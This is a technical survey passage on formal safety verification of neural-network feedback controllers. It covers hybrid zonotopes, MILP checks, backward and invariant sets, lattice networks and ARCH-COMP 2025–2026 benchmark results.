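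Most combinations of the binary variables violate the equalities and so represent empty sets. Ortiz and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂), and only 829 of its 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations represented nonempty sets.

They also tested a 12-neuron controller for a double integrator, a plant whose state consists of a position and a velocity. Of the 4,096 combinations of active and inactive neurons, 32 were possible. They then ran the loop for five cycles from a small box of initial states and combined the states from all the cycles into one long vector. This used 60 binary variables, but only eight combinations were possible. Each combination gives a sequence of affine control laws, and the long vector shows which initial states lead to which sequence.

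### The work moves to the safety check

A hybrid zonotope is quick to write down, but its description doesn't show which combinations are possible or whether any of them reaches the unsafe set. To find out, the program adds the equalities for the unsafe set and looks for values of ξ and s that satisfy all the constraints. This problem is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an LP in which some variables can take only discrete values. The loop is safe over the interval if no cycle's MILP has a solution.

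Solving MILPs is NP-hard in general. A solver typically begins by letting each binary variable take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the problem into an LP. If this LP has no solution, neither does the original problem. Otherwise, the solver fixes one binary variable at −1 and then at 1, and repeats the process for both cases. Each LP without a solution rules out every activation pattern that agrees with the choices made so far. In the worst case, the solver must still check exponentially many patterns.

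The loop x⁺ = 1 − 2|x| shows how much this can save. After 20 cycles, the star method has more than a million copies of the interval [−1, 1]. The hybrid zonotope has 40 binary variables, 161 continuous variables and 140 equalities. In the first LP, the outputs of the two neurons are never negative, and their sum is at most

(x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The next state, 1 minus twice this sum, is therefore between −1 and 1. The same argument applies in every cycle, so the solver can prove without fixing any binary variables that the state never leaves this interval.

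This depends on good values for α and β. With α = β = 100, the encoding is still exact, but the first LP allows the two outputs to add up to 100 and the next state to be as low as −199. The solver then has to fix binary variables to prove the same result. It's therefore worth computing each neuron's range before building the hybrid zonotope.

### Exact forward sets and their reduction

Zhang and Xu, in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, first computed exact sets as a growing list of constrained zonotopes. This method resembles the star method and solves one LP for every set, cycle and unsafe region. They then replaced the list with a hybrid zonotope.

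The original construction cuts the set at each neuron's boundary and joins the two parts into a new hybrid zonotope. Each part keeps all the variables of the set before the cut, so the description roughly doubles in size with every neuron that splits the set. Fifteen neurons could add 32,767 binary generators, whereas the later encoding adds 15.

Zhang and Xu tested the original construction on a double integrator for two cycles, starting from the two squares described above. The error compares the size of each final set with that of the exact set:

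| Method | Time (s) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid zonotope | 0.146 | 0 |
| List of constrained zonotopes | 0.312 | 0 |
| Affine bounds on the network | 0.032 | 3.34 |
| Affine bounds, initial set divided | 2.297 | 0.23 |
| Semidefinite programming | 108.77 | 0.79 |
| Semidefinite programming, initial set divided | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

The safety check used a nonconvex, star-shaped unsafe region. It took 0.016 seconds with one MILP per cycle and 0.063 seconds with separate LPs for the constrained zonotopes. The test covered only two cycles of a small loop, so it doesn't show how either method scales.

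Zhang and Xu also give three ways to reduce a hybrid zonotope:

- **Relaxing binary variables.** The program lets some of them take any value between −1 and 1. Each one relaxed can halve the number of polytopes in the union.
- **Combining parallel generators.** If two continuous generators point in the same direction and affect the equalities in the same proportion, the program can replace them with their sum. This doesn't change the set.
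- **Removing an equality.** The program uses an equality to eliminate one continuous variable, but then can't enforce that variable's limits of −1 and 1. In the neuron encoding, eliminating ξ₃ would mean that s = −1 no longer forces ξ₁ to be 1, so an active neuron's output could be lower than its input by up to α. The program therefore chooses the equality and variable that add the least error.

On a four-dimensional model of a vehicle's sideways motion, computing the exact set for one cycle took 0.062 seconds, and computing the reduced version took 0.079 seconds with an error of 0.08. The reduction takes extra time at first and can save time only in later cycles or in the safety check.

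Zhang and Xu state that relaxing all the binary variables in their original construction gives the convex hull of the reachable set. This holds for one splitting neuron but not in general. Suppose two neurons both receive the input x, which lies between −1 and 1. Their outputs are always equal, so the true output set is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). After the first neuron, the relaxed set is the triangle with corners (0, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Cutting this triangle where the second neuron's input is zero leaves the point (0.5, 0) in the set, although it isn't in the convex hull. In their proof, Zhang and Xu combine the pieces in pairs and overlook the later cuts. The relaxed set is still a valid over-approximation.

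### Exact backward reachable sets

The backward reachable set of a target contains every state from which the loop reaches the target after a given number of cycles. If the target is the unsafe set, these are the states to avoid.

For the loop x⁺ = x − 0.5·max(0, x) with states from 0.2 to 0.25 unsafe, the backward sets are [0.4, 0.5] for one cycle and [0.8, 1] for two. The forward stars gave the same intervals earlier. The backward computation doesn't need an initial set, so it also finds states outside the original range of −1 to 1, such as those in [1.6, 2] for three cycles.

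With hybrid zonotopes, the program starts with all pairs (x, u), where x is a state in a chosen range and u is the network's output for x. It keeps the pairs for which Ax + Bu lies in the target and drops u. The remaining states form another hybrid zonotope, which becomes the target for the previous cycle. The size grows linearly, as it does for forward sets.

*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* tests this on a double integrator whose controller has 15 neurons. Keeping the control input between −1 and 1 takes two more neurons. The set for five cycles has 352 continuous generators, 85 binary generators and 265 equalities. Computing all five sets took 0.045 seconds, and solving the MILPs that proved the loop safe took 0.639 seconds. In a second test, with four state variables and two control inputs, the sets took 0.012 seconds and the MILPs 0.745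 seconds. The safety check took more than 90% of the time in both tests.

In the double integrator test, two methods that over-approximate the backward sets took 1.23 and 11.7 seconds and gave false alarms.

For a plain safety check, forward sets are usually the better choice because the initial set is small, so few neurons switch between active and inactive over it. The backward method has to cover a much larger range of states, which in this test was −40 to 40 for both variables. But once the program has the backward sets, it can check them against any initial set within that range.

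### Recurrent networks and a limit on binary variables

In 2026, Zhang and Xu extended both directions to loops in which recurrent networks represent the controller and the plant. The program links the networks' internal states in consecutive cycles through shared variables, so it never pairs internal states from different runs.

The program first computes a range for each neuron and uses binary variables only for neurons whose input may be either positive or negative. If the ranges are too wide, the description contains some unnecessary binary variables but remains exact. If the user limits the number of binary variables, the program applies the triangle relaxation to the neurons with the smallest triangles.

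The test system has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. A network with four hidden neurons replaces the plant and one with eight replaces the controller. The cumulative number of splitting neurons was 3, 5, 6 and 9 after the four cycles. An exact description of the last set therefore needs only 9 binary variables, although the states passed through all 12 hidden neurons in each cycle. With a limit of two binary variables, the sets were visibly larger but still contained the exact ones. The paper gives no running times.

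The sets are exact for the two networks, not for the carts, because the plant network only approximates their motion.

Zhang and Xu also used backward sets to find runs that end in an unsafe region. In the example, they computed the set of states for each cycle and combined these sets as if they were independent. The result contains every unsafe run, but also sequences that join states from different runs. Ortiz and colleagues avoided this by putting the linked states into one long vector.

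### Finding the affine regions one at a time

Reachable Polyhedral Marching, Vincent and Schwager's method, lists a network's affine regions by moving from each region to its neighbours. Each side of a region lies on the boundary of at least one neuron, so crossing it turns that neuron on or off.

In a deep network, a neuron that turns on or off can also switch later neurons. Suppose one neuron computes r = max(0, x) and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, r). Both are on when x is positive. When x becomes negative, the first neuron turns off, so the second receives an input of zero and turns off too. Vincent and Schwager proved that only two kinds of neurons can change when the program crosses a side: those whose boundary contains that side, and those whose input is zero throughout the current region. The program can therefore compute the neighbouring region's activation pattern directly.

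Shared sides connect all the regions, so the search eventually finds every one. The program needs to keep only the activation patterns in memory, to avoid visiting a region twice, and can save the inequalities and affine functions to disk. If it stops early, the regions found so far are still correct.

Backward sets are easier to compute than forward sets here. If the loop computes x⁺ = Mx + r on a region and the target is Hx⁺ ≤ g, the states that reach the target are those in the region with

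HMx ≤ g − Hr

This works even if M isn't invertible, and the program doesn't have to eliminate any variables.

### Invariant sets and regions of attraction

An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. If the set contains no unsafe states, every run that starts in it stays safe for an unlimited number of cycles.

Vincent and Schwager look for an equilibrium in each region by solving x = Mx + r. The equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of M have absolute values below 1. Around a stable equilibrium, they construct a small invariant polytope from which every run converges to the equilibrium. The backward sets of this polytope are also invariant, and each contains the previous one.

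For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + 1.5·max(0, x − 1) has a stable equilibrium at 0 and an unstable one at 1.5. The interval [−1, 1] is invariant because every state in it moves halfway towards zero at each step. Its first three backward sets are [−2, 1.25], [−4, 1.375] and [−8, 1.4375]. The upper end approaches 1.5 but never reaches it. The program can stop after any number of steps, and the set it has found will be invariant.

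This computation is faster if the loop is a homeomorphism, meaning that it has a continuous inverse. The backward set of a connected set is then also connected, so the program can start inside it and explore only neighbouring regions. To test whether the loop is a homeomorphism, the program computes the determinant of the top-left r × r block of each region's matrix M, for every size r. The loop is a homeomorphism if, for each r, these determinants are nonzero and have the same sign in all regions.

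A network with 40 neurons, trained to imitate an oscillator, passed this test. Over ten steps it had 33,946 regions, but the program needed to explore only 2,735 of them, which reduced the time from 16 minutes to one minute.

The largest example was an aircraft taxiing along a runway under a controller that uses camera images. Vincent and Schwager combined the controller with networks that model the camera image and the aircraft's motion. The combined network had 93,298 regions, which took 44 hours to list. It had two stable equilibria, so where the modelled aircraft settles depends on where it starts. After 51 backward steps, the sets of starting states that lead to one equilibrium or the other consisted of 13,805 polytopes.

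In another test, they looked for the states from which some choice of torque could keep a pendulum within its permitted range forever. Computing this invariant set took ten hours and produced 958 polytopes, even though the learned pendulum model had only 217 regions and the method lists regions efficiently.

### Two-level lattice controllers

In *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) reduce the number of pieces by using a different type of network. A two-level lattice network computes N affine functions of the state. It then takes the minimum over each of M groups of these functions and outputs the largest of the M minimums. ReLU neurons can compute minimums and maximums, so this is still a ReLU network. For example, −0.5·max(0, x) is the minimum of 0 and −0.5x, a lattice with two affine functions and one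 group.

The output can switch from one affine function to another only where the two are equal. N functions form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each output has at most that many boundaries. With N = 32, two state variables and one output, there are at most 496 lines, which divide the plane into at most 123,257 regions. In general, for p state variables and m outputs, the number of regions is at most on the order of

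mᵖN²ᵖ/p!

Ferlez and Shoukry proved that, for a fixed number of state variables, the time to compute the exact next set from one polytope is polynomial in the size of the network. They contrast this with the exponential worst case for star sets.

The advantage over ordinary ReLU networks is smaller than this contrast suggests. For a fixed depth and number of state variables, an ordinary network also has only polynomially many pieces, by the bound of Froese and colleagues. The exponent for a lattice, however, doesn't depend on depth. A lattice can represent any function that a ReLU network can, but it needs a separate affine function for each one that occurs in the network, and there may be far more of these than neurons.

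The time bound also rises steeply with the number of state variables, p. It includes a factor of (mN) to the power 2ᵖ⁺¹ because the program eliminates variables when it maps the polytopes. The exponent is 8 for two state variables and 128 for six. Storing the pieces as stars would avoid the elimination.

The theorem covers only one cycle. In the next cycle, the program has to repeat the computation for every polytope it has produced. With N = 32 and two state variables, the bound is about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ polytopes after two cycles and 3 × 10²⁵ after five. The bound is polynomial in N for a fixed number of cycles, but exponential in the number of cycles.

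For their experiments over three cycles, Ferlez and Shoukry used boxes instead of exact sets. Their program, L-TLLBox, divides the current box into smaller cubes until the controller's output barely varies over each cube, then finds a box around all the next states. (The printed pseudocode updates this box using only the controller's output. It should use the next state, Ax + Bu.)

Ferlez and Shoukry tested 40 lattice controllers with N = M = 8, 16, 24 or 32, and gave each run up to four days. L-TLLBox finished all 40. NNV's approximate method finished the ten smallest and one with N = 16. On that N = 16 controller, L-TLLBox took 25 seconds and NNV took 139,000 seconds. For the 11 controllers that both finished, L-TLLBox's final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's. Ferlez and Shoukry leave extending L-TLLBox to exact sets for future work.

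## Nonlinear plants, larger controllers and benchmark results

A linear plant maps every star to another star, but a nonlinear plant bends the star's flat sides, so in general no finite list of stars describes the next reachable set exactly. The program can still compute the control set exactly, but it has to enclose the plant's next states in a larger set, which makes the whole analysis an over-approximation.

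### What changes in the plant step

Adaptive cruise control is a common test case. A car follows a lead car, and every 0.1 s a ReLU network sets the following car's acceleration. Tran and colleagues describe each car with the equations

x′ = v

v′ = γ

γ′ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v²

Here x is the position, v the speed, γ the actual acceleration and a the requested acceleration. A prime marks a rate of change. The actual acceleration approaches the requested one within a second or two. The last term represents friction.

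Without friction the plant is linear, and a program can compute the states at each sample exactly even though time is continuous. Solving the third equation over 0.1 s with a constant a gives

γ(k+1) = e^(−0.2)·γ(k) + (1 − e^(−0.2))·a(k) ≈ 0.819γ(k) + 0.181a(k)

The speed and the position have similar formulas, so the star update from the control-cycle section applies. Forward Euler, a common shortcut, keeps the initial rate of change constant for 0.1 s, which gives 0.8γ(k) + 0.2a(k) instead. An exact analysis of that formula is exact only for this approximate model of the car. The states between samples follow curves, so a program that must cover them needs an enclosure even for a linear plant.

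Friction adds the nonlinear term v². A program can split it into a linear part and a remainder:

v² = 50v − 625 + (v − 25)²

For speeds between 15 and 35 m/s, the remainder lies between 0 and 100, so it changes γ′ by at most 0.01. The program keeps the linear part in the plant matrix and treats the remainder as a disturbance. If the requested accelerations stay the same, the disturbance makes each car's position uncertain by about 5 cm after five seconds. Linearising again around the current set in every cycle is more precise. If the speeds in that set differ by at most 1 m/s, the remainder changes γ′ by at most 0.000025.

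NNV passes nonlinear plants to CORA, which encloses the next states in zonotopes. If a program passes the states and control inputs as two separate sets, it loses the information about which inputs go with which states. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) warn in *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that simply combining a network tool with a tool for nonlinear equations causes severe overestimation.

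### Cruise control in 2019 and 2020

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues published four cruise controllers with 3, 5, 7 and 10 hidden layers of 20 neurons, so each has between 60 and 200 hidden neurons. In the test, the lead car suddenly brakes with a = −2 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 cycles, the distance between the cars in metres must stay above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in m/s. NNV proved the 100-neuron controller safe in 305 s on average.

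The same benchmark appeared in the first neural-network round of ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) again gives NNV's result for the 100-neuron controller only. Sherlock, which replaces the network with a polynomial and a bounded error, took less than 4 s to cover 1 m of the lead car's 20 m range of starting positions, so 20 such runs would take less than 80 s. A first-degree polynomial was accurate enough, which suggests that the controller is nearly linear over these states.

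A larger network doesn't always make the analysis slower. On a car model with a 500-neuron controller, Sherlock spent 2% of its time on the network and 97% on the plant. On another benchmark, NNV produced no result because CORA kept splitting the plant's states until it ran out of memory.

The cruise-control test is also easier than it sounds, and a proof of safety is not evidence that the controller brakes. The cars start at least 79 m apart, and the lead car is faster at first. Ignoring friction, a following car that kept its speed would still be 67 m behind after five seconds, when the required distance is about 52 m. It would have to accelerate at about 0.9 m/s² throughout to violate the requirement.

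In their 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues made the task much harder. The lead car braked with a = −5 m/s² and started only 59 to 62 m ahead. In the first case in the table, a following car that kept its speed would end up within 11 m of the lead car. To be safe from every initial state in that case, the controller has to brake at more than 3 m/s² at some point. The researchers used the approximate star method, with and without friction:

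| Lead car's initial speed (m/s) | Linear plant | Time (s) | With friction | Time (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29–30 | safe | 9.60 | unsafe | 346.62 |
| 28–29 | safe | 9.45 | unsafe | 277.50 |
| 27–28 | safe | 9.82 | unsafe | 289.70 |
| 26–27 | unsafe | 17.80 | unsafe | 315.60 |
| 25–26 | unsafe | 19.24 | unsafe | 305.56 |
| 24–25 | unsafe | 18.12 | unsafe | 372.00 |

The nonlinear cases took 23 times as long on average. The "unsafe" verdicts rest on counterexamples from NNV's random simulations.

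Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to the friction term, since they had trained the controller on the linear model. But at 30 m/s, friction lowers a car's acceleration by only 0.045 m/s², which shortens the distance it travels in five seconds by about half a metre. Friction also slows the faster car more, which here is the following car, so with the same control inputs it should slightly increase the distance between the cars. The controller might respond poorly to the small change in speed, but some other difference between the two models could also have contributed.

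### Cruise control in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

ARCH-COMP used the same 12 benchmarks and the same server in both years, so the times are comparable. Its cruise-control benchmark includes friction but has the milder braking of 2019. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, and Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these times for a controller with five layers of 20 neurons:

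| Tool | 2025 (s) | 2026 (s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| immrax | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| JuliaReach | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.53 | 2.92 |
| CORA | 3.09 | 3.18 |
| NNV | 26.75 | – |

Every tool proved the controller safe. immrax solved a slightly different problem, in which the controller updates continuously instead of every 0.1 s.

NNV was not among the four tools that took part in 2026, and neither were the newer star-set tools NNV3 and StarV. Sasaki and colleagues do not explain NNV's absence. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* that the four participants' results passed an independent repeatability check.

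### What the 2026 tools compute

The four tools all enclose a ReLU network's output in a single set or between bounds instead of computing its exact image, so they avoid the growing list of stars. If the result is too loose, they usually divide the initial set.

**CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes with powers and products of the variables, so their sides can be curved. Curved sides also help enclose ReLUs tightly. For inputs between −1 and 1, the parabola (x + 1)²/4 exceeds max(0, x) by at most 0.25, while the best enclosure between two parallel lines is 0.5 high. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA encloses that run in reachable sets, because a simulation alone can be inaccurate.

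**CROWN-Reach** bounds the network's output from above and below by linear functions of its input. For a ReLU, the upper bound is the upper edge of the star method's triangle, and the lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The tool uses Taylor models for the plant, each consisting of a polynomial in the initial state and time plus an interval that contains the error. It combines the linear bounds with these polynomials symbolically, which preserves much of the dependency between states and control inputs. It can analyse the parts of a divided initial set in parallel.

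**immrax** converts the control loop into a larger system, and a single trajectory of that system gives the bounds of a set containing every reachable state. For example, if x′ = −x + w and the disturbance w is between −0.1 and 0.1, the lower bound follows l′ = −l − 0.1 and the upper bound follows u′ = −u + 0.1, so solving these two equations bounds every run. immrax supports boxes and polytopes in inequality form.

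Its assumption that the controller updates continuously can change the verdict. In a pendulum benchmark, the other tools proved a controller correct that updates every 0.05 s. With continuous updates, immrax found a run that violates the specification. (The 2026 report also lists a violation for immrax in a table entry on attitude control, but the text says that immrax verified this benchmark.)

**JuliaReach** encloses the network's output in zonotopes and uses Taylor models for the plant. For a ReLU controller that steadies a cart on a spring, it had to divide the initial set into 240 boxes. After its developers rewrote the Taylor-model libraries, the time for this benchmark fell from 232 s in 2025 to 66 s in 2026.

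### Which benchmarks remain difficult

All the controllers in the competition have fewer than a thousand neurons, and their size is only weakly related to how hard they are to verify. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took between 7 and 11 s on the controller with 500 neurons.

Long runs with frequent controller updates are harder to verify. One controller that balances a pole on a cart updates every 0.02 s, for 500 cycles over ten seconds. Only CORA proved it correct, and only with the initial box shrunk to 40% of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

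No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark for the full initial set, although its plant is linear. The controller uses tanh, and the speed limit is a nonlinear function of the distance. JuliaReach proved the controller safe when the range of initial velocities was half as wide.

The ranking of the tools changes from one benchmark to the next. For a quadrotor controller, CORA completed the verification in 33 s, CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes, and JuliaReach couldn't decide the case. For one of the double-pendulum controllers, CROWN-Reach took 67 s, JuliaReach took 14 minutes, and CORA couldn't decide the case.

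### Aircraft collision avoidance in closed loop

The ACAS Xu experiments described earlier tested single networks at one moment. In closed loop, the aircraft keep moving and the previous advisory helps select the next network. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network scores "clear of conflict" and left and right turns at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

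Stars can represent the choice of advisory exactly. The first advisory is chosen where y₁ is no greater than any of y₂, y₃, y₄ and y₅, which adds four inequalities to the star's predicate. If several advisories are possible within one star, the program splits it into one star per advisory and passes each to a different network in the next cycle.

The exact method fails because the networks take as inputs the distance and angle to the other aircraft, which are nonlinear functions of the two positions. Even if the speeds and headings are known, so that an advisory moves every possible position by the same vector, the networks' inputs no longer form a polytope.

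Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, analysed ten encounters, including two tail chases and a head-on approach, with a new advisory every two seconds. They handled the geometry in two ways:

- For NNV, they added the distance and two angles to the six state variables and derived differential equations for them. This gave a nonlinear plant with nine variables.
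- For nnenum, they kept the six variables and linearised the networks' inputs numerically around the current set. The program also splits a set when an angle passes 180 degrees. Such a linearisation guarantees safety only if the program also bounds its error.

According to the NNV analysis, the aircraft stayed safe in all ten encounters. But each analysis started shortly before the first turn and included uncertainty about the aircraft's position only from that point. When the other aircraft approached from behind and both position coordinates were uncertain, the sets kept splitting until the program ran out of memory, so only one coordinate was made uncertain.

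These proofs cover the surroundings of ten chosen encounters, far fewer situations than Clavière and colleagues analysed by joining boxes.

The competition includes a related system, VerticalCAS, which tells the pilot to climb or descend. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 ft below, the pilot is descending, and the two must be more than 100 ft apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds. The pilot can choose between up to three accelerations in response to an advisory. Most tools simplified this by assuming that the pilot always picks the middle one, or always the one that leads closest to the other aircraft:

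| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and, in 2025, NNV agreed on all eight cases. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration and got the same results.

The last two rows can't be used to judge the quality of the networks, because no advisory could have kept the aircraft at least 100 ft apart in those cases. If the other aircraft is 129 ft below, the two come within 100 ft after two seconds even with the strongest climb that the benchmark allows, one third of the acceleration of gravity.

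The "safe" verdict for the worst acceleration isn't a complete proof either. The choice that brings the aircraft closest in one second may trigger an advisory that helps later, so a different sequence of choices could be more dangerous.

### Which systems still suit exact analysis

Exact analysis requires a piecewise linear plant and controller. To be practical, it usually also requires few state variables, a small initial set and no more than a few dozen cycles, as in the braking study. The extra time is most worthwhile when users need a definite answer or the complete set of initial states that lead to a violation.

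VerticalCAS fits these conditions better than any other competition benchmark. It runs in discrete time with ReLU networks, and the only initial uncertainty is in the altitude difference, which has a range of 4 ft. For a fixed sequence of accelerations, this range shifts by a known distance every second, so the networks' scores depend on one uncertain number. There are at most 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such sequences for each initial descent rate, plus the branches where the advisory changes within the range. An exact program could probably check them all and settle the 19.5 ft/s case for every choice the pilot can make.

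If the plant is almost linear, like the cruise-control model with friction, a linear model with a bounded disturbance keeps most of the star method's precision. The disturbance causes more splits, so it makes sense to merge the stars into boxes first and keep the full list of stars only for the initial states that remain undecided.

For strongly nonlinear plants, or controllers with tanh or sigmoid functions, the tools in the 2026 competition are a better starting point. An exact ReLU computation does little to reduce the total error if most of it comes from the plant. If one tool returns an undecided result, it can help to divide the initial set or to try another tool, since the tools succeed on different benchmarks.

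Retraining the controller, where that is still possible, may help verification more than switching tools. Sasaki and colleagues compare two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses single states, and the second was trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 s to verify the first and 2.3 s to verify the second. JuliaReach could verify only the second.
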